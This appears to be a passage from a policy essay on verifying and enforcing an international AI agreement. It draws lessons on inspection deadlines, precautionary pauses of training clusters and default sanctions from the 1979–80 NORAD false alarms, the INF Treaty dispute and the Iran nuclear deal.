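If an inspection has a loss of 2, a ladder therefore just delays the response when the inspectors would be too late for at least 80% of real breaches. If the risk to the host's secrets raises the loss to 17, as in the earlier AI example, that limit falls to 24%.

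The formula also assumes that immediate sanctions stop a breach at once, but many would not. A country that loses its supply of new chips can keep training on the ones it has. Suppose sanctions imposed today would be too late 70% of the time, and waiting for inspectors would raise this to 80%. Immediate sanctions then have an expected loss of 50(1 − p) + 70p, and inspecting is the best choice when confidence is between 33% and 73%. Only the extra time that an inspection takes counts against it. Urgency is therefore a good reason to skip an inspection in favour of a measure that works within hours, but not in favour of a trade embargo.

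### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

In 1979 and 1980, the US missile warning system reported Soviet attacks that were not happening, and American officers had to climb a ladder within minutes. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that ran the system, shared its data with three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts conferred. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three levels of conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and counted how often officers had reached each one.

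| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | Held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Comparing and judging the data | 3,850, of which 147 concerned possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and starting steps to help forces survive an attack | 4 |
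| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Deciding how to respond | None, then or earlier |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts five threat assessments, including an alarm on 6 June 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment, so the correct count is probably four.

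On 9 November 1979, a test simulation of an attack got into the live system, and NORAD's screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House military aide William Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to his superiors. Brown said officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They held a threat assessment conference and dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him.

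Brown's account may be too flattering. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, states in a headline that NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with a clear dismissal after six minutes.

A faulty chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980 by putting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then 200. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but they still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. They had instructions to do this on any indication of an attack, because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Brown's memo to the president, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), records that the crews received the order in under two minutes and stood down after 33.

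The officers doubted the display from the start. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the same chip caused another alarm. The bomber crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

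### What made it work in minutes

The officers got a great deal of practice from holding about seven display conferences a day, mostly over harmless events such as a change in a sensor's position. An AI verifier that inspected a site once every few years would not get such regular practice, though it could run exercises.

They also had independent sensors. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars tracked the missile itself, so one fault was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. In October 1979, a radar indicated with high confidence that a missile would land off the coast of Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, noted that the duty officer should technically have called in the defense secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object turned out to be part of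 an old rocket falling out of orbit.

The early steps also had preset limits. A bomber crew that had started its engines still could not leave on a nuclear mission without orders from senior civilian and military leaders. Hart and Goldwater thought the head of Strategic Air Command needed the authority to take these modest steps without asking anyone. They also wanted the people who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it.

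Starting their engines made the bombers less likely to be destroyed on the ground. This provided no evidence about whether missiles were coming, but it made waiting to find out safer. Missile submarines at sea could retaliate even after an attack, so the president did not have to finish climbing the ladder before the missiles landed. Such measures lower d in the formula.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. On 3 June the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, although the officers had made up their minds much sooner. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" once everyone knew the data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

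### The risk in reversible steps

The bomber crews could switch their engines off again, but the Soviet Union might have seen them start. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, reports that about 100 B-52 crews received the order to start their engines on 3 June, that missile crews went to a higher state of alert and that a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. If Soviet commanders had readied their own forces in response, American officers might have taken this as confirmation of the attack. Borning compares this danger to the mobilisations that led to the First World War.

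The Pentagon saw no rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June, but officials would not rule out another false alarm setting off a chain reaction. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained secretly to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). American diplomats told their allies that the fighters had carried no nuclear weapons and had turned back within minutes. They suspected Moscow wanted to use the incident to weaken support for new missiles in Europe, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979).

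The GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to launching nuclear weapons. Both can be right, because officers who are not expecting a war find it easier to blame a warning on a computer error. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports in one night, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey. The jets were a flock of swans, and the other three reports were also wrong or had innocent explanations. But together the reports looked like the start of a Soviet attack, and one general reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's war plan.

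Strategic Air Command also took alert steps before the warning had been carefully assessed. When the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from submarines in March 1980, the command changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). After the June alarms, the Air Force began requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. Brown had another reason to want fewer false alarms: people who had seen too many might ignore a real one.

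An early step in an AI dispute could cause the same trouble if it looks like preparation for a more severe step. If the accusing government readied its cyber forces while inspectors were travelling to a data centre, the host might copy its models to a hidden site for safekeeping. That would itself be a breach, and the accuser would take it as proof of the original suspicion. Letters and record requests carry much less of this risk.

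### How quickly an AI breach could do harm

Disputes about AI allow more time than a missile attack in some cases and less in others. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in their draft treaty. If the work divides evenly, 10,000 chips could do it in 28 hours and 100,000 in under three. (They call the assumed efficiency optimistic. At the more cautious speed used earlier for the data centre, the times would be about two and a half times as long.)

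Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, so a run that just crosses it is probably not an emergency, but one 100 times as large might be. That larger run would take about 117 days on 10,000 chips, or about 12 days on 100,000.

Under the draft treaty's deadlines, an inspection could begin on the sixth day at the earliest. The last column is based on dividing six days by the length of the banned activity. This assumes that the inspection also finishes on the sixth day, that suspicion arises at a random moment during the activity, and that the harm comes when the activity ends.

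| Activity | Time it takes | Chance that a six-day procedure is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips | 117 days | 5% |
| The same run on 100,000 chips | 12 days | 51% |
| Run of 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 chips | 28 hours | 100% |
| Copying a finished model over a fast connection | 13 minutes | 100% |

A six-day ladder leaves plenty of time in the first row, is barely useful in the second and is useless in the others. It is generally useful only if the activity lasts longer than seven and a half days, or about 25 days if the inspection puts important secrets at risk. If the Council took two weeks to approve an inspection, the whole procedure would last 20 days, longer than the run in the second row.

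Noticing the problem takes time too. At the data centre with three weeks of unexplained power use, a 12-day run would have finished before all those readings were collected. Daley lists timely detection among the basic tests of an agreement for this reason. To catch fast runs, a verifier has to act on a day or two of odd readings, which means more false alarms.

Deadlines that suit today's chips will also become too long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the agreement is sustainable only through month 18.9. Negotiators could partly address this by tying each deadline to the shortest time in which known clusters could complete a dangerous run, and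 recalculating it every year.

A finished training run does not have to cause irreversible harm if the model stays where the verifier can find it. Inspectors can have a model deleted from a data centre, but they can't do the same for copies they don't know about. The 13 minutes in the table is the time needed to copy a model with a trillion weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), stored at one byte each, over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. If the site's outgoing connection carried only 10 million bits a second, copying the same model would take more than nine days. Such a limit would hamper a site that serves many customers, but it might be tolerable at a cluster used only for training. It would have to be in place before any suspicion arose, because nobody could impose it in 13 minutes. It also wouldn't stop an employee from leaving with the model on a hard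 drive, so the searches at the gate that Scher and colleagues propose would still matter.

Incident reports in 2026 have taken much longer than any of these time limits. Australia did not learn of the June Medicare incident until September, at least two months later. A government cannot use its right to an answer within five days if it does not know about the incident.

### Stopping the clock

A precautionary pause could make waiting safer, as starting the engines did for the bombers, because a paused run cannot finish while the inspectors work. Baker and colleagues reserve the pause for emergencies. They would also let the verifier take other actions against imminent risks, which could include limiting a site's outgoing data.

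Suppose a pause adds a loss of 10 and reduces d from 0.8 to 0.1. At 30% confidence, inspecting during a pause has an expected loss of 10 + 11.5 + 2.4, or 23.9. That is lower than the expected loss from doing nothing (30), inspecting without a pause (30.7) or imposing sanctions (35). The pause would still be worthwhile if it added a loss of up to about 16. If the suspected run is slow and d is only 0.05, a pause can prevent at most 1.2 of expected loss, so the verifier should let the chips run while it investigates.

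The financial cost of a pause is easier to estimate for one cluster than for a country. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would have cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips lose their value evenly over four years, two idle weeks waste about $30 million, not counting staff, power contracts and lost customers. In the earlier example, 200 honest data centres produced 24 false alarms a year. Pausing one site for two weeks after each alarm would cut the country's annual computing time by less than 0.5%. Pausing all 200 sites for two weeks over a single suspicion would cut it by nearly 4%. A verifier should therefore pause only the suspected cluster unless it has evidence that the work is spread across several sites.

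A pause can't stop work on a hidden cluster or the use of a model that somebody has already copied. A violator with a second site could even accept a pause at the first to appear to act in good faith, while losing little. The 0.1 in the example accounts for these possibilities, and the figure could be much higher if a rival has many hidden chips.

Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand a pause, whereas the MIRI draft would let the United States or China veto one. The missile-warning system suggests a compromise: the head of the verifier could pause one cluster for a few days on their own authority, but only the Council could extend the pause. The Air Force's later rule about comparing two sources is also worth borrowing. Odd power readings alone might justify a request for records, but a pause would require a second, independent sign, such as an employee's report. An accusing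 government should not be able to order a pause itself, because it could use one to slow a competitor.

The pause order also needs an end date, because a precaution can continue after the reason for it has gone. On 3 June 1980, the command aircraft in Hawaii took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had already triggered its departure. A pause that lapsed after 14 days, unless the verifier reported new evidence, would leave time for the six-day procedure and some analysis. Days on which the host kept inspectors out should not count, or a guilty host could keep them out until the pause lapsed. A pause with no end date would partly penalize a party that nobody had found guilty.

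### Incidents that skip the ladder

In the fastest incidents, even a decision to pause may come too late if officials first wait for proof of harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, May 2026) proposes that three kinds of incident should go straight to international escalation: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its own system.

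The accompanying paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), gives three conditions that together justify escalating before any harm is confirmed: there is little time to intervene, inaction is likely to lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer may notice that someone has stolen its model but cannot see what the thief does with it.

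Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU's AI Act generally require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. By contrast, the World Health Organization's regulations require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

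Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, some of them with invented variations. Five warranted escalation under the criteria, two a lower-level alert and three no international response. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The exercise did not test how the rule would work between rival governments, one of which might be hiding the incident.

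In this proposal, escalation means that governments coordinate to contain the danger, whether or not anyone is at fault. Likewise, under the smallpox rule, reporting a case leads to help and precautions rather than punishment. Governments therefore don't have to wait for evidence of harm before escalating an incident on the list, but they still need the evidence required for sanctions before imposing them. An AI agreement could adopt the list on those terms, with immediate notification of all parties and a short pause of the affected cluster where that could still help.

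Stolen weights are the hardest case, because pausing work at the developer's site cannot recover them. If investigators trace the copy to a data centre in another country, that country's government could agree to cut the site's outgoing connection and let inspectors in. If the government refuses and the copy could be sent anywhere within minutes, d is close to 1 and no early step is fast enough. The other states then face the original choice at the original threshold, with only the evidence they already have.

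## Whether severe steps follow when the evidence is strong

A violator can tolerate questions and inspections if it expects governments to stop there. Iklé and the enforcement school thought governments often would. Two long disputes, over a Russian missile and over Iran's nuclear programme, help test that view. The accusers eventually took severe steps in both, but they acted late against Russia, and they once punished Iran while inspectors were reporting that it had complied.

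### A Russian missile, 2014 to 2019

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The dispute centred on the 9M729, a cruise missile that Russia fires from mobile launchers. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* explained in November 2018 how Russia seemed to have disguised it. The treaty allowed longer test flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia used this exception to fly the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Russia thus developed a banned weapon through tests that could each pass as lawful.

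The table compares American actions with the missile's progress. Most of the dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Some deployment figures come from *9M729 (SSC-8)*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and from a German newspaper report summarised in Army Recognition's *Russia has more SSC 8 cruise missiles than expected with conflictual range*.

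| Date | What the United States knew or did | How far the missile had got |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | Noticed suspicious activity, told members of Congress from late 2011, raised it with Moscow in 2013 | In flight tests |
| July 2014 | Published a finding that Russia was in violation | Still in tests, which ended by 2015 |
| November 2016 | First meeting of the treaty's commission on the dispute, without progress | Production beyond what tests would need |
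| December 2016 | No new step | One battalion moved from the test range to an operational base |
| December 2017 | Second commission meeting, research on a US missile, economic measures against the companies involved | At least two battalions |
| 4 December 2018 | 60 days' notice to return to compliance | Several battalions, fewer than 100 missiles |
| 2 February 2019 | Suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal | Four battalions with 64 missiles, according to the German report |
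| 2 August 2019 | Withdrew | In service, with no treaty against it |

The United States published its breach finding more than two years before the first battalion reached an operational base. The period in between was probably the best time to apply pressure, because Russia had less to give up then. But the commission did not meet about the missile until a few weeks before the battalion moved, and the economic measures came a year after the move.

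American officials had reasons to go slowly. The Obama administration thought the treaty still served American interests. James Mattis, who was about to become defense secretary, told senators in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The most severe response under the treaty was to leave it, which would also free Russia from the limit. Coats thought Russia wanted to build the missiles while the treaty still bound the United States. Withdrawal ended that advantage but did not remove any Russian missiles, so in Iklé's terms it restored the balance at best and did not punish Russia.

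Russia denied the breach, and its officials did not acknowledge that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017. They then said that its longest flight from the Kapustin Yar test range had covered less than 480 kilometres. They also accused the United States of three breaches, involving target missiles, armed drones and the MK-41 launchers at its missile-defence sites in Europe, which Russia said could fire cruise missiles. Coats called these accusations false. Podvig and Woolf found that Russia had raised the first two as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent those in response to the American finding. The launcher complaint looks more like retaliation, because Russia made it on 28 July 2014, the same month as the finding, according to NTI's *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019).

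In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused because looking at a parked missile would not tell them how far it could fly. The officials had shown some NATO allies their evidence that the missiles in the two sets of tests were identical, and those allies supported the American conclusion, but most other countries had to take the central claim on trust.

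Later events support the American account. A Ukrainian military source said that a 9M729 fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukraine is at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019, so this is not quite proof of what the missile could do in 2014.

The 60-day notice was the first time the United States attached both a deadline and a consequence to its demand, and it carried out the threat on time. By then, the White House counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, also citing China's missiles, so Russia had little reason to think that destroying the 9M729 would save the treaty.

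Waiting also raises the penalty needed to deter a violation. Suppose a violator gains 20 for each year that it keeps a banned weapon. A penalty imposed after one year has to exceed 20 to outweigh the gain, and one imposed after five years has to exceed 100. The Soviet Union gave up its radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1989 partly because it wanted the next arms treaty, which Washington could withhold. Russia was not seeking such a treaty in 2014, so Washington lacked that leverage.

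Podvig and Woolf add that US–Russian treaties normally leave each side strong enough to survive a significant violation and respond in time. Five years of argument was bad for the missile treaty but left neither country defenceless. An agreement on the most powerful AI systems might not give its parties that margin of safety.

### Iran from 2005 to 2018

In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. Its board called this non-compliance only in September 2005, by a vote of 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. Britain, France and Germany spent much of the intervening time negotiating a suspension of uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

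Iran kept adding enrichment machines, going from 164 running together in the spring of 2006 to about 19,000 installed by 2013. Much harsher American and European sanctions on its oil and banks from 2012 probably helped bring about the nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and more inspections, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift most nuclear-related sanctions.

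The deal set deadlines for handling IAEA requests to enter suspicious sites. The IAEA and Iran had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the question. If they could not agree, a commission of the eight parties had 7 days to recommend a solution, and Iran had 3 more to carry it out. Five of the eight votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. Iran could vote on its own case but had no veto, whereas the MIRI draft would give one each to the United States and China.

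Twenty-four days is little time for diplomacy, but it might be enough to clear out a small laboratory. It is also twice the length of the 12-day training run in the earlier example.

No request is publicly known to have gone through the whole procedure. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two sites in Iran under its separate inspection agreement, which normally allows access within 24 hours. Iran did not let inspectors in until that August and September, after the IAEA's board had passed a resolution demanding cooperation. The procedure was fast on paper, but it did not help because the governments with the power to invoke it did not do so.

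The deal also had a severe step, which diplomats called "snapback". Any country in the deal could notify the Security Council that another was in "significant non-performance". The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western veto could bring the sanctions back, and Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran as it normally could.

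The deal slowed Iran's nuclear programme substantially while all the parties kept to it. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, kept no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched material and removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The limits caused most of this slowdown, rather than the ladder, although the threat of snapback gave Iran another reason to keep to them.

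The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. President Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, including limits that would expire, and not to a proven breach. The United States took a severe step against a country that had passed its inspections, whereas critics of graded responses worry about governments that see strong evidence and do nothing.

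Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them in stages, roughly 60 days apart, and described each stage as reversible. These steps formed Iran's own response ladder, but they also resembled Schelling's example of the child who wades into the water little by little. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, most of the way to the roughly 90% that weapons normally use.

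### A second finding, then war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The board cited Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at several undeclared sites, much of it connected with work from the early 2000s. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the visit never happened. The United States joined the attack nine days later.

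Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the board's vote was not its main cause. Even so, military force followed the breach finding without the UN sanctions that should have come in between. Other states may conclude that cooperating with inspectors offers little protection once a powerful rival has decided to attack.

The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also ended the inspections that could have measured the damage. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. By the agency's standard measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency cannot establish how much exists now or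 where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so would expire on 18 October. They offered to extend this deadline if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but judged that Iran had not done enough. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, Russia and China failed to get a six-month delay, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

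Escalation by default therefore worked as its designers intended, even though Russia could have vetoed ordinary sanctions in the Council. It did much less to change Iran's conduct. Russia and China declared the return of sanctions invalid, and Iran abandoned an arrangement for new inspections that it had made with the IAEA earlier that month.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included more strikes on nuclear sites (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In June, American officials described a draft memorandum that would require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). By 21 November, talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute,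 mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

Inspectors have still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to access. Iran's envoy replied that blaming his country for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster, but the argument has some force. A country that expects more bombing has a reason to hide its sites whether or not it is building a weapon, so Iran's refusals are weaker evidence of weapons work than North Korea's were in 1993.

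The IAEA is now asking for "incremental steps" back to inspections, which amounts to starting again from the lowest step (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Meanwhile, Iranian members of parliament are debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

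### Small breaches and powerful violators

These two disputes involved important weapons and determined governments. Most breaches are smaller, and governments have tended to respond to small ones with consultation, even when the treaty calls for something stronger.

Strong evidence does not always lead to severe steps. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium and, years earlier, separated a tiny amount of plutonium. The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The board expressed serious concern, noted that the amounts were small and that South Korea was cooperating, and did not report the case. South Korea's confession left almost no doubt about the breach, but the breach was not grave enough for a severe step.

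Iraq received the response the text prescribes. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme, and the board found Iraq in non-compliance and reported it that July. The case differed from South Korea's in more than scale, since Iraq had just lost a war and was already under UN sanctions, while South Korea was an American ally.

The violator's identity matters under the other weapons treaties too. The permanent members of the Security Council and their allies have been practically immune to punishment through these treaties. When the United States and Russia missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons, the other parties required more reports and visits. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that a military programme had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, a sign of serious breaches of the ban on biological weapons.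 The United States and Britain responded with talks and an agreement on mutual visits. In 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks.

A few well-known cases are not enough to separate the effect of scale from the effect of power, and they leave out undiscovered breaches. They are still discouraging for an AI agreement, because its two most important parties would both be permanent members of the Security Council. Any severe step against them would have to come from elsewhere.

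Consultation is often the right response to a minor breach, and supporters of a response ladder would recommend it. But governments might classify a grave breach as minor because the violator is powerful. Negotiators could make this harder by agreeing in advance which breaches are grave. For example, a training run above the limit could count as grave whoever ran it, and a late declaration could count as minor unless it was part of a pattern.

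### Making escalation the default

Snapback is the best-known example of a design that escalates unless somebody stops it. The US House of Representatives proposed another during the missile dispute. In its version of the 2018 defense bill, the treaty's ban would no longer bind the United States under American law if the president determined that Russia had tested, produced or still possessed a banned missile. Before passing the final bill, Congress replaced this automatic consequence with a requirement to report on possible sanctions.

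An AI treaty could state that deliveries of new chips to a violator stop 14 days after the verifier finds a breach, unless the other parties vote to continue them. Governments that wanted to ignore the breach would then have to vote publicly to continue deliveries. The suspension would also be lawful because the treaty would provide for it.

In a council of only the United States and China, a rule that escalation continues unless both vote to stop it would transfer the veto from the suspect to the accuser. The automatic step should therefore require a finding by the verifier, after the suspect has had a chance to answer, rather than an accusation alone.

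Snapback lacked this protection. One country could trigger it by believing that another was in significant breach, without any independent finding. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and nearly all governments ignored Washington's announcement that UN sanctions were back. Even when a default overrides a veto, other governments can still refuse to enforce a decision they consider illegitimate.

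### What a mistaken finding would cost

Imposing sanctions by default stops governments from excusing violators but also makes it harder for them to spare innocent parties. In the earlier example, inspectors visited 1,000 suspicious sites at 30% confidence and flagged 240 violators and 70 innocent parties. Suppose that when sanctions need a vote, governments approve them against 40% of the violators and 10% of the innocent parties, because the evidence against the innocent looks weaker on a second reading. Suppose also that when sanctions apply unless a vote stops them, they fall on 95% of the violators and 70% of the innocent parties.

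In the third row of the table, every flagged party gets a second, independent inspection before the default takes effect. A missed breach still counts as a loss of 100, a false sanction as 50 and an extra inspection as 2. The totals leave out the first round of inspections, which is the same in every row.

| Procedure | Violators sanctioned | Innocent parties sanctioned | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
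| Sanctions need a vote | 96 | 7 | 20,750 |
| Sanctions follow unless a vote stops them | 228 | 49 | 9,650 |
| The same, after a second inspection | 182 | 5 | About 12,600 |

Compared with requiring a vote, the default catches 132 more violators and wrongly punishes 42 more innocent parties. Given the harm assigned to each kind of error, the default is clearly better. It would stop being better if a false sanction did more than 314 units of harm, about three times as much as a missed breach.

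A suspension of chip deliveries might fall well below that limit, but a military strike, which counted as 900 in an earlier example, is far above it. Governments that fear a missed breach enough could reach the opposite result. However, the same reasoning also favored striking sites with normal power readings, so no agreement should make force the default response.

The second inspection is not worthwhile at the original figures, because it lets 46 more violators escape. It becomes worthwhile when the harm from a false sanction exceeds about 117. A short suspension of chip deliveries could therefore follow one finding, but a longer or broader embargo should require a second.

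Snapback also made errors hard to correct. To lift the restored sanctions, the Council would have to pass a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. An AI agreement could still impose sanctions by default but have them lapse after, say, 90 days unless the verifier repeated its finding on current evidence. As with a precautionary pause, days on which the party refused inspectors should not count towards the limit.

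A party can also escape the procedure by leaving the agreement. The missile treaty required six months' notice and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three, but neither notice period would help much against a 12-day training run if inspectors had to leave as soon as notice was given. An AI agreement would need to keep its limits, inspections and automatic penalties in force until the notice expired. Even then, the departing government could expel the inspectors, and the other parties would have to decide for themselves how to respond.
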